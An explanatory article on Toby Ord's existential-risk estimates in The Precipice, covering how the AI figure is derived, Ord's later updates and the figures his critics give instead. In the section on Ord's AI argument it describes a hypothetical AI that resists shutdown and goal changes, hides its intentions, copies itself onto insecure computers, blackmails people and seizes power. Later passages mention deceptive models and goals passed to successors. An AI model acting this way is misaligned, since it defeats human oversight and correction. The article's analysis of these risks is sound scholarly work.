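# Toby Ord's The Precipice and its probability estimates for existential risks, including AI

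## The book, its table and what the numbers mean

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, by the Australian philosopher Toby Ord, was published in March 2020. Ord was then a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. He had already founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and had helped to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Ord argues that humanity has had the power to destroy its own future since the first atomic test in 1945, but has not become wise enough to handle that power. He calls this period the Precipice. He thinks it can last a few centuries at most, because a species that keeps running risks this large will not survive much longer than that. In the sixth chapter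 he estimates the probability that each major risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His estimate is 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence and 1 in 6 for all risks combined.

Ord estimates the chance of an *existential catastrophe*. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about the book, he defined this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an *existential risk* as the risk of such a catastrophe. By potential he means the value of the best futures that humanity could still realistically reach. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. A high death toll alone is not enough. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, but European civilisation did not collapse, and Ord does not count the plague as having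 come close to an existential catastrophe. He also uses "humanity" broadly. If people one day handed the future to digital beings who made something excellent of it, he would count those beings as heirs, but he would consider it a catastrophe if our successors' existence had little value.

Ord's numbers are *credences*, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A credence can be based on an observed frequency but doesn't have to be, and most of these risks have no frequency to observe.

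| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
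| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-caused) risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

### How to read a row

Ord warns in his caption that a lot of uncertainty remains. He asks readers to take each number as the right order of magnitude, and says each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that is a range of about 1 in 30 to about 3 in 10.

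Some readers thought even this claimed too much. Michael Aird (2020), in the otherwise admiring *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, was surprised that anyone could be sure of the order of magnitude on such a topic, even after a decade of thinking about it. He allowed that the uncertainty differs between risks. Asteroid risk has real data and fairly good models behind it. A risk put at 1 in 10 cannot be a hundred times higher, but it could be a hundred or a thousand times lower. Aird also saw a kinder reading, that Ord would not be at all surprised by an error of a factor of 3 and thought a larger one possible. That reading fits the word "easily" but not the talk of the right order of magnitude. Another reader suggested that the factor of 3 is simply the largest error from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which is √10, or about 3.2. The phrase may come from there,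 though 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 are not powers of ten, and rounding error is different from doubt about the number before rounding.

Ord's own account of the AI figure implies a wider spread than the caption does. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in the week of the book's release, he asked listeners to imagine the probability that somebody far better informed than anyone alive would give. He does not know that probability, so he spreads his belief over a broad range of candidates and takes the average. In an invented example, if he thought 1% and 19% equally likely to be the answer such a person would give, his credence would be 10%, with an even chance that the well-informed answer was ten times lower. He accepted that a little new evidence could move the big, uncertain numbers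 in the table furthest.

In his table, Ord dates each catastrophe to its point of no return, which may come long before the deaths. For an asteroid, that is the last moment when a deflection mission or a stockpile of food could still have prevented the catastrophe. Warming that passed such a point in 2100 would therefore count towards this century's risk even if the collapse came in 2400.

The other convention is that Ord builds humanity's likely response into the figures. If people went on mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the total at about 1 in 3, a figure he leaves out of the table. He halves it because he expects people to react as AI and biotechnology mature, once near misses and open displays of their power become impossible to ignore. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove in time. He told Wiblin and colleagues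 that in some sense 1 in 3 should perhaps be the headline, since it shows how much risk a serious effort could remove. But he found "business as usual" hard to define, whereas a plain probability is a best guess at whether the thing will happen. Each row therefore combines a judgement about how dangerous something is with one about how well people will deal with it.

### What stands behind the rows

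Humanity's long survival supports the table's estimates for natural risks, but not its other estimates. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving 2,000 of them is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰. This is about 2 in a billion if the risk is 1% a century, 14% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 82% if it is 1 in 10,000. Our survival therefore almost rules out a natural risk of 1% a century, is weak evidence against 1 in 1,000, and is what we would expect at 1 in 10,000. The argument covers all natural hazards together, including undiscovered ones.

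*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At any rate above 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Above 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been less than 1 in 10. These bounds are roughly 1 in 140 and 1 in 870 per century, well above the 1 in 10,000 that Ord gives for all natural risks together, so the record of *Homo sapiens* alone is not enough to support an estimate that low. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* comes close, with a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

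Survivorship bias is an obvious worry, because only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so a long record might just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that survivors of a very dangerous world would usually have a short record. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years and science took a million years to develop on average, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so within about 1,000 years and would see only that much history behind them. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of 2, however slowly observers tend to arise. The reply fails if science needs a nearly fixed period of close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of arriving early. They find that implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years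 before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Ord can also check some natural risks individually. Astronomers put the chance of an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hitting Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the next century they put it at a hundredth of that or less, because they believe they have found all the asteroids of that size near Earth and that none is on course to hit. Comets that large strike about as often but are much harder to detect in advance. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption above the threshold size is about 1 in 200 a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes therefore implies that about one such eruption in fifty would be an existential catastrophe, and that fraction is already a matter of judgement.

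None of this applies to dangers that our ancestors did not face. Pandemics are a borderline case, which is why "naturally" is in quotation marks in the table. Air travel spreads disease faster than anything in the long record did, but medicine and quarantine reduce the danger, and Ord guesses that these effects roughly cancel out. He had trouble finding a way that nuclear war or climate change could destroy humanity. He still gives each of them 1 in 1,000, because with changes so large and so fast he finds it hard to be more than 99% confident that humanity would come through. He gives other environmental damage the same figure on similar grounds. Aird suspected that this last figure was too high, but admitted that he had no real argument for that view.

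The largest estimates in the table rest almost entirely on judgement. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics more than 300 times higher than the risk from natural ones because somebody may be trying to kill as many people as possible. He gets the AI figure by multiplying a rough 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If the combined risk of 1 in 50 were split evenly, each of the five would get 1 in 250, four times the figure for nuclear war. This surprised Aird, who concluded that Ord must consider at least some of the five much riskier than nuclear war.

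Tobias, a commenter on Aird's post, argued that if engineered pandemics, the unforeseen risks and the "other" ones each have around a 3% chance of ending humanity, smaller disasters of the same kinds, such as ones that kill a tenth of the population, should be much more common, yet nobody has seen any. Others replied that most of these dangers come from technologies that do not exist yet, and that some hazards may have no small version. For example, an AI with the means and the motive to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone. These replies weaken the objection, but they don't show that the right number is 3% rather than 0.3%.

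Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers for 80,000 Hours, asked Ord about the tendency for the least precedented risks to get the highest probability estimates. Ord agreed that the connection was strong and said that the more precedent a risk has, the more data there is to confirm that its rate is low.

### Working the total

Added together, the rows come to 19.0%. That is slightly too high as a total, since it counts twice any future in which two of the catastrophes would have happened. If the risks are independent, the right method is to multiply the chances of escaping each one:

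0.9 (AI) × 0.967 (engineered pandemics) × 0.967 (unforeseen) × 0.98 (other) × 0.997 (all the rest) ≈ 0.822

If the risks in the table are independent, they combine to a 17.8% chance of existential catastrophe, or 1 in 5.6, which Ord reports as 1 in 6. But a world that handles AI badly may well handle biotechnology badly too, and the more the risks occur in the same futures, the lower the total. The total cannot be lower than 10%, the largest single estimate in the table, or higher than 19%, the sum of all the estimates.

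The four largest rows make up about 98% of that sum, and AI alone makes up more than half. Everything with a track record, from asteroids to nuclear weapons, adds about a third of one percentage point. The total therefore depends mostly on the AI figure. Changing that figure alone by the factor of 3 that Ord allows in his caption would move the total down to about 12% or up to about 36%. Without the AI row, the total would be just under 9%.

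### What the AI row covers

For a number that matters this much, its subject is surprisingly unclear. Aird pointed out that Ord never says exactly what he means by "unaligned" AI, and that the table has no other row for AI. He listed five things the label might cover:

- AI that is not trying to do what its operators want, and may seize power to pursue its own goals
- AI that is trying, but makes a catastrophic mistake
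- AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
- AI that serves the values people think they have, when their real values are different
- AI with no goals of its own that makes the world more dangerous as a side effect, for instance by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers

Most of Ord's discussion concerns the first, which he calls the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions "other threats", including people gradually handing over more power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. He does not say whether the 1 in 10 includes them. Leaving them out as negligible would be strange, since the table includes a risk of 1 in a billion. If he left them out for some other reason, the total risk from AI is higher than 1 in 10. Aird, who thought that several of the five might matter a good deal, said this would make him more worried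 than the table does.

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord described the 10% as the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and loses control of the future in a bad way. That would seem to include a gradual loss of control as much as a sudden seizure of power. Misuse is harder to classify, because some people would still be in control.

Ord was much clearer about extinction. Wiblin had introduced the table as a list of the chances of human extinction, but Ord said later in the conversation that he was not claiming AI to be an extinction risk. He thought even an AI that had gone badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. It might keep people alive and use them for its own goals. That would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could no longer shape its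 future. So a forecast that gives human extinction from AI a 2% chance, for example, does not contradict Ord's 1 in 10 for existential catastrophe from AI.

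## Ord's case for giving numbers and for 1 in 10 on AI

Ord gives numbers because he thinks words hide disagreement. In the sixth chapter of *The Precipice* he points out that some people read "highly unlikely" as one chance in four and others as one in fifty. The phrase also often suggests that a risk is small enough to set aside, but even a very small probability can matter when the whole future is at stake. And calling both asteroids and engineered pandemics "serious" gives readers no way to compare them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that writing an entire book in such terms would have been almost irresponsible, because readers would not have known whether he meant something like one in a million or something much higher. He compared a one-in-a-million risk to the danger of a drive to the shops, which still justifies wearing a seat belt.

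Ord also writes that he would love to be pinned down, because others can then see where he has gone wrong. Some writers avoid numbers to prevent this. Aird's complaints about individual rows suggest that Ord's approach works. Aird could hardly have objected that Ord put environmental damage too high if Ord had only called it a grave concern.

Ord tries to keep these judgements apart from the science. His discussion of asteroids gives the astronomers' probability of an impact, which he thinks people can stand by. The table gives his own guess about whether humanity would lose its future as a result. He told Wiblin and colleagues that two pages on a risk need not compel anyone to accept his figure, and that he included the figures because readers would want to know what he thought. This is candid, but it makes the AI figure hard to refute. Showing that 1 in 10 does not follow from the book's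 pages on AI is not an objection, since Ord never said it did. A critic has to challenge the judgements behind it, and the most basic of these is where to start.

### Where to start when evidence is thin

Koehler put the cautious view to Ord in the same interview. When the evidence is weak, one might start with a low probability and stay close to it, reasoning that humanity has not died out yet and so probably won't. Ord associates this sceptical prior with a certain tradition in science, in which anyone making a radical claim must prove it and everyone else may stay near zero until then. He thinks that rule may be useful for running a discussion, for instance where false positives are common or people are biased, but a poor way to form beliefs. "You should take a realistic stance on everything," he said. His exception for cases where false positives are common could matter here, because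 AI ranks highest among his estimates, and the top item in a ranking of noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate (the "optimizer's curse").

Ord starts instead from an overall impression and adjusts it as evidence comes in, which he calls the mainstream Bayesian approach. He said the typical AI researcher sees an even chance of machines overtaking humans in intelligence. If that happens, he would begin with some reasonable chance, anywhere from 5% to 95%, that humans will no longer be in control. He sees no reason to begin near zero. With plenty of evidence, people who started with different estimates would end up agreeing, but he accepts that there isn't enough evidence here for that.

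The philosopher David Thorstad takes the opposite view, a version of the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He thinks that anyone who gives a bold and initially implausible claim more than a trivial probability should argue for it at length, and that making up a number is no substitute for that argument.

The result of Bayesian updating depends heavily on the starting probability. Updating multiplies the old odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 2% to 10% takes evidence about 5 times likelier if the claim is true, while moving from 1 in 100,000 to 10% takes evidence about 11,000 times likelier. An analogy and the worries of some well-placed researchers might be strong enough for the first move, but hardly for the second. So two people could follow Bayes' rule, agree on the strength of every piece of evidence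 and still end up thousands of times apart. Ord is right that his method is ordinary Bayesian practice, but Thorstad's is too, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify a starting probability.

The dispute is therefore about whether the claim is extraordinary, and that depends a good deal on which of two fair descriptions one uses. "A new technology will end human control of the future" sounds like many earlier predictions of doom. "People will build something more intelligent than themselves and stay in charge of it" also sounds bold, and Ord thinks that people who are confident of it often don't realise how strong a claim they are making.

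But Ord doesn't think uncertainty alone is grounds for alarm. Koehler objected that if it were, the most alarming dangers would be the ones nobody had thought of. Ord agreed that something has to limit the worry. For AI, he pointed to the role of intelligence in humanity's rise and the reasons a goal-directed system would have for deceiving people. Without those arguments, he would be much less concerned. He also thought that not knowing what form AI will take counts against very high estimates, such as 90%. He and Thorstad both think the claim needs a supporting argument, but they disagree about how much is needed.

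People also mean different things by caution. Ord describes an early conversation about the atomic bomb between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility of a bomb, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the bomb would work and take precautions. Ord heard the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Everyone there wanted "conservative assumptions" about progress, but half meant that progress might be slow and half that danger might come early. Szilard's kind of caution is a sensible guide to action, but Ord presents his table as a list of beliefs, so by his own standard he should not adjust the numbers up or down out of caution.

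### From 50% and 20% to 10%

Ord's calculation for AI has two factors:

chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century × chance that humanity then loses control of its future ≈ 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

He bases the first factor partly on surveys. The online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the book's pages on AI, which describe a 2016 survey of more than 300 leading machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord warns that this shows only what experts find plausible, not when such AI will arrive. He told Wiblin and colleagues that surveys of the public also give about 50% for the century, that his own knowledge of the field fits this, and that anyone with a wildly different number should have to explain it. If anything, his 50% is low, because his century runs to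 about 2120 and researchers who see an even chance by 2061 must see a higher one by 2120.

For the second factor, Ord compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans control their own future and chimpanzees don't, which he attributes to intelligence in a broad sense that includes communication and teamwork. A system that surpassed people in almost every domain would take that advantage away, so without a very good plan, people should expect to lose control of their future. Possible plans include building AI that always obeys people and building AI that wants what they want. According to Ord, the few researchers working on such plans find them far harder than they expected, and these researchers are the leading voices of concern.

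Ord explains the difficulty using the methods of the time. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its reward, as defined by a "reward function". Designers can write this function by hand, or the system can infer it from human behaviour, such as an expert flying a drone. Ord thinks that neither method can yet capture human values, because they are too subtle to write down, hard to infer from behaviour, and different from person to person. The system would end up with a flawed copy of them, and the more power it had to change the world, the more the missing parts would matter.

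Such a system could be dangerous without fear or malice. It would collect less reward if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that. For similar reasons it would resist changes to its goals, gather money and computing power, and hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it. Ord argues that the system would understand that nobody wanted this, in reply to sceptics who sometimes joke that the story needs an AI clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that. The unsolved problem is how to build a system that would then change its goals instead of working around the people who object.

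The AI wouldn't need robots either. Ord imagines it hiding thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, taking over millions more, emptying bank accounts, and paying or blackmailing people to act for it. Human criminals have already done all of this hacking and extortion. He admits that the last step, from criminal network to world power, is more speculative, but notes that Hitler and Stalin gained enormous power by persuading others to fight for them.

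This argument describes how things could go wrong, but it doesn't yield 20%. Ord gets that number by asking why anyone would be more than 80% confident that humanity will keep control when the people working on the problem are not very hopeful. Wiblin added that it would be odd to be 95% confident in the safety of something that nobody has built or knows how to build. Koehler saw a reason for an estimate below 20%, since the disaster would come from people's own actions and nobody would want it. Ord answered that states built nuclear arsenals knowing what they could do. He also expects the evidence of danger to stay ambiguous, so that some developers will think the risk is 50% and others 2%, and those who think it is 2% will go ahead.

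Ord departs from the same 2016 survey on how dangerous AI would be. Seventy per cent of the researchers agreed with the broad argument that advanced AI might pose a risk, and half put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome from AGI at 5% or more. Ord finds it remarkable that a field's typical leading researcher would say this about its ultimate goal, but 5% is a quarter of his own 20%. Using the typical researcher's figures for both factors gives 50% × 5%, or 2.5%. The comparison is rough because an "extremely bad" outcome may not be the same as an existential catastrophe. Even so, most of the gap between 2.5% and 10% comes from the weight Ord gives to his own reading of the argument and to the views of specialists in alignment, the work of making AI share human goals. These specialists have thought about the problem more than other researchers have, but many of them probably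 chose the work because they were already worried.

An estimate of 2.5% would not trouble Ord much. When Wiblin suggested that somebody might be 95% confident of a good outcome, Ord said that this was not unreasonable and that an overall risk of 2% was "just not all that different" from his own figure. Little evidence is needed to move an estimate by a factor of five in such an uncertain area, and he thought people should do much the same things at 2% as at 10%. That is right about whether AI risk deserves a serious effort, but less convincing about which risk should come first. If the AI estimate is 2% and the other estimates are unchanged, the total falls to about 10.5%, and engineered pandemics, at 3.3%, move well ahead of AI.

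All these figures already assume that people respond to the danger. Ord doesn't say how much of his 1 in 3 for a world that mostly ignores the risks would come from AI, but doubling each of the four largest rows happens to give that total:

0.8 (AI) × 0.933 (engineered pandemics) × 0.933 (unforeseen) × 0.96 (other) × 0.997 (all the rest) ≈ 0.667

That is a 33% chance of catastrophe, with AI at 20%. If the chance of building the AI stayed at 50%, the chance of then losing control would be 40%. If the risk is divided this way, Ord's 20% includes a large reduction for work nobody had yet done in 2020. He hoped people could help bring that work about by making the case in terms everyone could care about.

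### What Ord has said since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 lecture at an effective altruism conference, Ord reassessed four of the largest risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen for two reasons. Humanity had acted to reduce its emissions, which were now heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much warming those emissions cause. When he wrote the book, the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. The newer range was 2.5 to 4°C, which made the extreme cases that worried him less likely.

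Nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse in 2026, and Ord thought stockpiles would probably grow again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out.

He found the picture on pandemics mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected the first to take at least a couple of years. But health institutions did worse than he had expected, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous carried on much as before. Covid also tested his assumption that a frightening event would make people take the risks seriously, which was why he had halved his total estimate. People felt they had a common enemy for a few months before politics divided them again. Biosecurity experts had expected a rush of spending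 followed by neglect, but there was no rush of spending even at first.

The changes in AI risk were mixed too. In the book, Ord had worried mainly about agents, systems that pursue goals the way game-playing programs pursue a win. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not agents by nature and are trained on an enormous amount of human moral judgement. Ord thought the challenge had shifted from teaching AI about human values to making it care about them. He also suggested that such models might level off near human ability, an idea that later AI results have overtaken. But the largest companies in the world were now racing each other, and he feared they would rush out risky products and resist regulation. He was encouraged by how quickly governments had begun to take existential risk from AI seriously.

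He gave no new numbers in the lecture. He said the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much. Any AI risk between about 3% and 32% would round to 1 in 10, so the risk could change a lot without changing the figure.

Reinforcement learning has since undone some of the good news about language models. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described how it had given these models goal-seeking and even deceptive behaviour, which brings them closer to the agents he had worried about in 2020.

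In July 2026 Ord, by then a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, put a date on the first factor. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that his median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years away to more than a hundred. By transformative AI he meant systems that could take over the world and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. He thought "we don't know" was a better summary than any single year, and he could not rule out its arrival in nine months.

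If that interval leaves a tenth of the probability at each end, Ord gives transformative AI a chance of nearly 90% within a hundred years, compared with the book's 50% for something similar. With 90%, he could keep the second factor at 20% or the overall AI risk at 10%, but not both. Keeping the second factor at 20% would raise the AI risk to 18% (90% × 20%) and the total for all risks to about 25%. Keeping the AI risk at 10% would mean cutting the second factor to about 11%.

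Ord's remarks in 2026 don't settle which number to revise. He thought that AI would probably improve itself gradually, with people still involved, and that this looked somewhat safer than the sudden takeoff earlier writers had feared. He called it an extraordinary piece of luck that today's models reason in language people can read. But he also thought AI that speeds up AI research could add to the danger in several ways. Capabilities might advance faster than safety work, and a misaligned model might pass its goals on to its successors. A sudden jump could deprive society of the small accidents it usually learns from, or give one company an overwhelming lead.

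Wiblin's long summary of the conversation contains no new estimate of existential risk. It mentions a 1% chance of human extinction, but Ord was using that as an example. He said even 1% would mean about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, and that the effort to prevent it was nowhere near that scale.

The policies he supports have changed more visibly. In 2020 he wrote that those who urged caution agreed that AGI was decades away and typically called for research on alignment, not regulation. In the 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he supports a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, and says he has signed a public call for one. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause suggests that work will restart when the time is up, whereas a moratorium would stay in place until somebody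 made the case for lifting it. He would want that case to meet ordinary standards of evidence for imposing large risks on strangers, and at least half the people on Earth to agree. He does not yet know where the line should be, but mentions a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on how much they may grow each year, and a cap on the computing power that companies use to automate their own research. In his original calculation, alignment research aims to reduce the 20%, while a moratorium would aim to reduce the other factor, the chance that anyone builds such a system this century.

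## Those who put the AI risk much lower or much higher

One early critic kept Ord's 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity, but cut the 20% chance of then losing control to a tenth of one per cent. James Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, divides the route to catastrophe into four steps:

0.5 (people build AGI this century) × 0.1 (it can take power) × 0.1 (it has a reason to) × 0.1 (it keeps power for good) = 0.0005

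Fodor's estimate is 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's 1 in 10. He considered each of the last three steps "unlikely" and took that to mean a 10% probability. He didn't want the numbers taken very seriously, but he thought that setting out the steps gave readers more to argue with than the book did.

He distrusted the surveys behind the 50%. AI researchers had promised far too much in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s, and their training doesn't make them good at forecasting technology. Their answers also depended on the wording, with an even chance by 2061 when the question was about all tasks and by 2138 when it was about all occupations. He also thought that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would need substantially new ideas to reach AGI, because it was easy to fool, generalised badly and had no real understanding of the world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety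 researcher, replied that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is no reason to call the risk low.

Fodor argued that intelligence is not what matters most for taking power. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Ord's examples, Hitler and Stalin, were not among the most brilliant people of their generation, and both took over existing governments. Fodor thought an AI without a body would struggle to inspire the loyalty or fear that they did, and the people it used might turn on it. Shah replied that people already deal with each other through laptop screens. He added that one can replace "intelligence" with whatever ability does bring power, and future AI might be superhuman at that. Ord's own definition of intelligence already includes communication and teamwork, which is close to Shah's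 second point.

Fodor's best point is about motive. Ord's argument assumes a system that maximises a reward, but people often settle for what is good enough or act from habit, and an AI might too. Fodor also expected the first AGI to be a software copy of a human brain, which he thought people could raise much like a child. Shah preferred an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Researchers have traditionally tried to build machines that pursue a fixed objective as well as possible. Russell argues that a machine that fully succeeded would be disastrous, so safety depends on researchers changing that aim or falling short of it. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, thought this was like opposing bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole. He worried instead that training might give a system goals nobody had intended. Shah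 and Ngo both took the danger seriously but disagreed about why an AI would seek power, which lends Fodor's doubts some support.

The last step is the weakest. Fodor argued that an AI's goals could change, just as people are not bound by the goals evolution gave them, so human subjection might one day end. Shah saw no reason to expect an AI that had subjugated humanity to change in that particular direction, and put the chance of that below 1%.

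### What a chain of guesses does to the total

Multiplying many low guesses can make the total artificially low. Each added step lowers the total unless it gets a probability near 1, and people seldom give that to a step they have just argued is doubtful. The total also depends on how words are translated into numbers. If the three "unlikely" steps each had a probability of 25%, which is how some people read even "highly unlikely", the total would be 0.5 × 0.25³, or 0.8%, about sixteen times higher than 1 in 2,000.

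Each probability should also be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, which can change it a good deal. Shah reasoned that an AI able to overpower everyone would probably have surprised its makers, and that surprised makers would be less likely to have solved alignment. He estimated his own probabilities for the four steps, then repeated the calculation for a world with many AI systems that might act together.

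| Step | Fodor | Shah, one dominant AI | Shah, many AIs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AGI | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It can take power | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| It has a reason to | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| It keeps power for good | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Total** | **0.05%** | **1.2%** | **about 8%** |

Shah doubted that any single system would get far enough ahead of the others to dominate, so a chain that considered only one system gave him a low total. The same beliefs gave about 8% when the chain allowed for many systems.

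Long chains can also make the risk look too high. If a good future needed four safeguards to hold, and each had an 80% chance, all four would hold only 41% of the time. Ord's estimate is less prone to this distortion because it uses only two factors, but it combines more of the reasoning into a single figure, the 20%.

### The same number with different conditions

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Ord's institute, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. His estimate had fallen by about a factor of ten as he examined the classic arguments for AI risk. He said Ord's AI estimate was the only one in the table he meaningfully disagreed with, though he would probably lower the other human-caused risks too, since it is hard to kill nearly everyone and civilisations have recovered from past collapses. He still thought his figure was easily high enough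 to justify a lot of work. One reader suggested, as a rule of thumb, about 10% for people convinced by the classic arguments and about 1% for people who are unconvinced but still expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel found this reasonable, but added that anyone fully convinced might have to go well above 10%.

Shah's headline figure was 1 in 10, the same as Ord's, but it was the risk from misaligned AI if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing about it. Ord's figure allows for such efforts, and also for the chance that nobody builds AGI this century. To compare the two, Shah supposed that those efforts would halve his figure to 1 in 20, and set this against Ord's 1 in 5 for a century in which AGI arrives. He considered this fourfold difference small given the uncertainty. He later added about four percentage points for the possibility of a sudden jump in AI abilities,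 which raised his estimate to 9%, a little under half of Ord's 1 in 5.

### Engineered pandemics as a test case

Fodor treated engineered pandemics the same way, with five steps: a pathogen that could end humanity is possible, making it becomes feasible, somebody makes and releases it, public health measures fail everywhere, and medicine fails.

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

Ord's 1 in 30 is more than 10,000 times higher than this 2 in a million, although Fodor's figure covers only extinction.

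Putting both of Fodor's figures into Ord's table changes the total less than one might expect:

0.9995 (AI) × 0.999998 (engineered pandemics) × 0.967 (unforeseen) × 0.98 (other) × 0.997 (all the rest) ≈ 0.944

The total risk is still 5.6%, or about 1 in 18. Nearly all of it comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which Fodor did not change. This weakens his case that humanity is not at a precipice. Humanity has an even chance of lasting about four more centuries if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, and about twelve if it is 1 in 18. Twelve centuries is still very short compared with the 2,000 that humanity has already lasted. To reject Ord's picture, Fodor would have to lower those two estimates as well. That may not be hard, since Ord says less in defence of them than he does about AI.

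Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, searched the book for arguments supporting Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics, and found mostly facts that sceptics also accept. Ord describes accidental releases from laboratories and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. But a thousand-page study of that research for the US government modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Ord also describes a Soviet weapons programme with 9,000 scientists, but leaves out a leading expert's judgement that it never produced a weapon able to change the outcome of a battle.

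Steven Byrnes, a commenter, objected that the estimate covers the whole century, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is now, which nobody can have empirical evidence about yet. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the essay, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and that 3% still seemed ad hoc to him. The argument about AI is similar.

Thorstad also wrote that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of Ord's figure, and he later called this uncontroversial. Commenters asked how he knew, and one traced the claim to two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. Another noticed that he had cited a forecasting tournament selectively. He reported that skilled amateur forecasters there had lowered their median estimate of extinction from an engineered pathogen from 0.1% to 0.01%, but not that the experts had raised theirs from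 0.7% to 1%. An estimate of 1% is only about a factor of 3 below Ord's, which is the margin of error Ord gives. But about 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, so they may not represent their fields either, and neither side has shown what most experts believe.

### The case for higher numbers

Shah said in 2020 that he wouldn't be surprised if the typical researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, put the risk at around 50%. High estimates have since become common among people who work on AI risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and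 the mean was 34%. Nine said 70% or more.

The question covers some futures that Ord would not count. Several respondents noted that humans could lose power to successors who kept human values.

A bigger problem is that the sample included nobody with a view like Garfinkel's, let alone Fodor's. The lowest of the 59 estimates was 5%. One critic complained that the organisers chose guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos promoting some of those ideas, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that many guests had made up their minds beforehand and that their views varied widely. The guests' views did vary, but all of them already considered the risk serious enough to work on.

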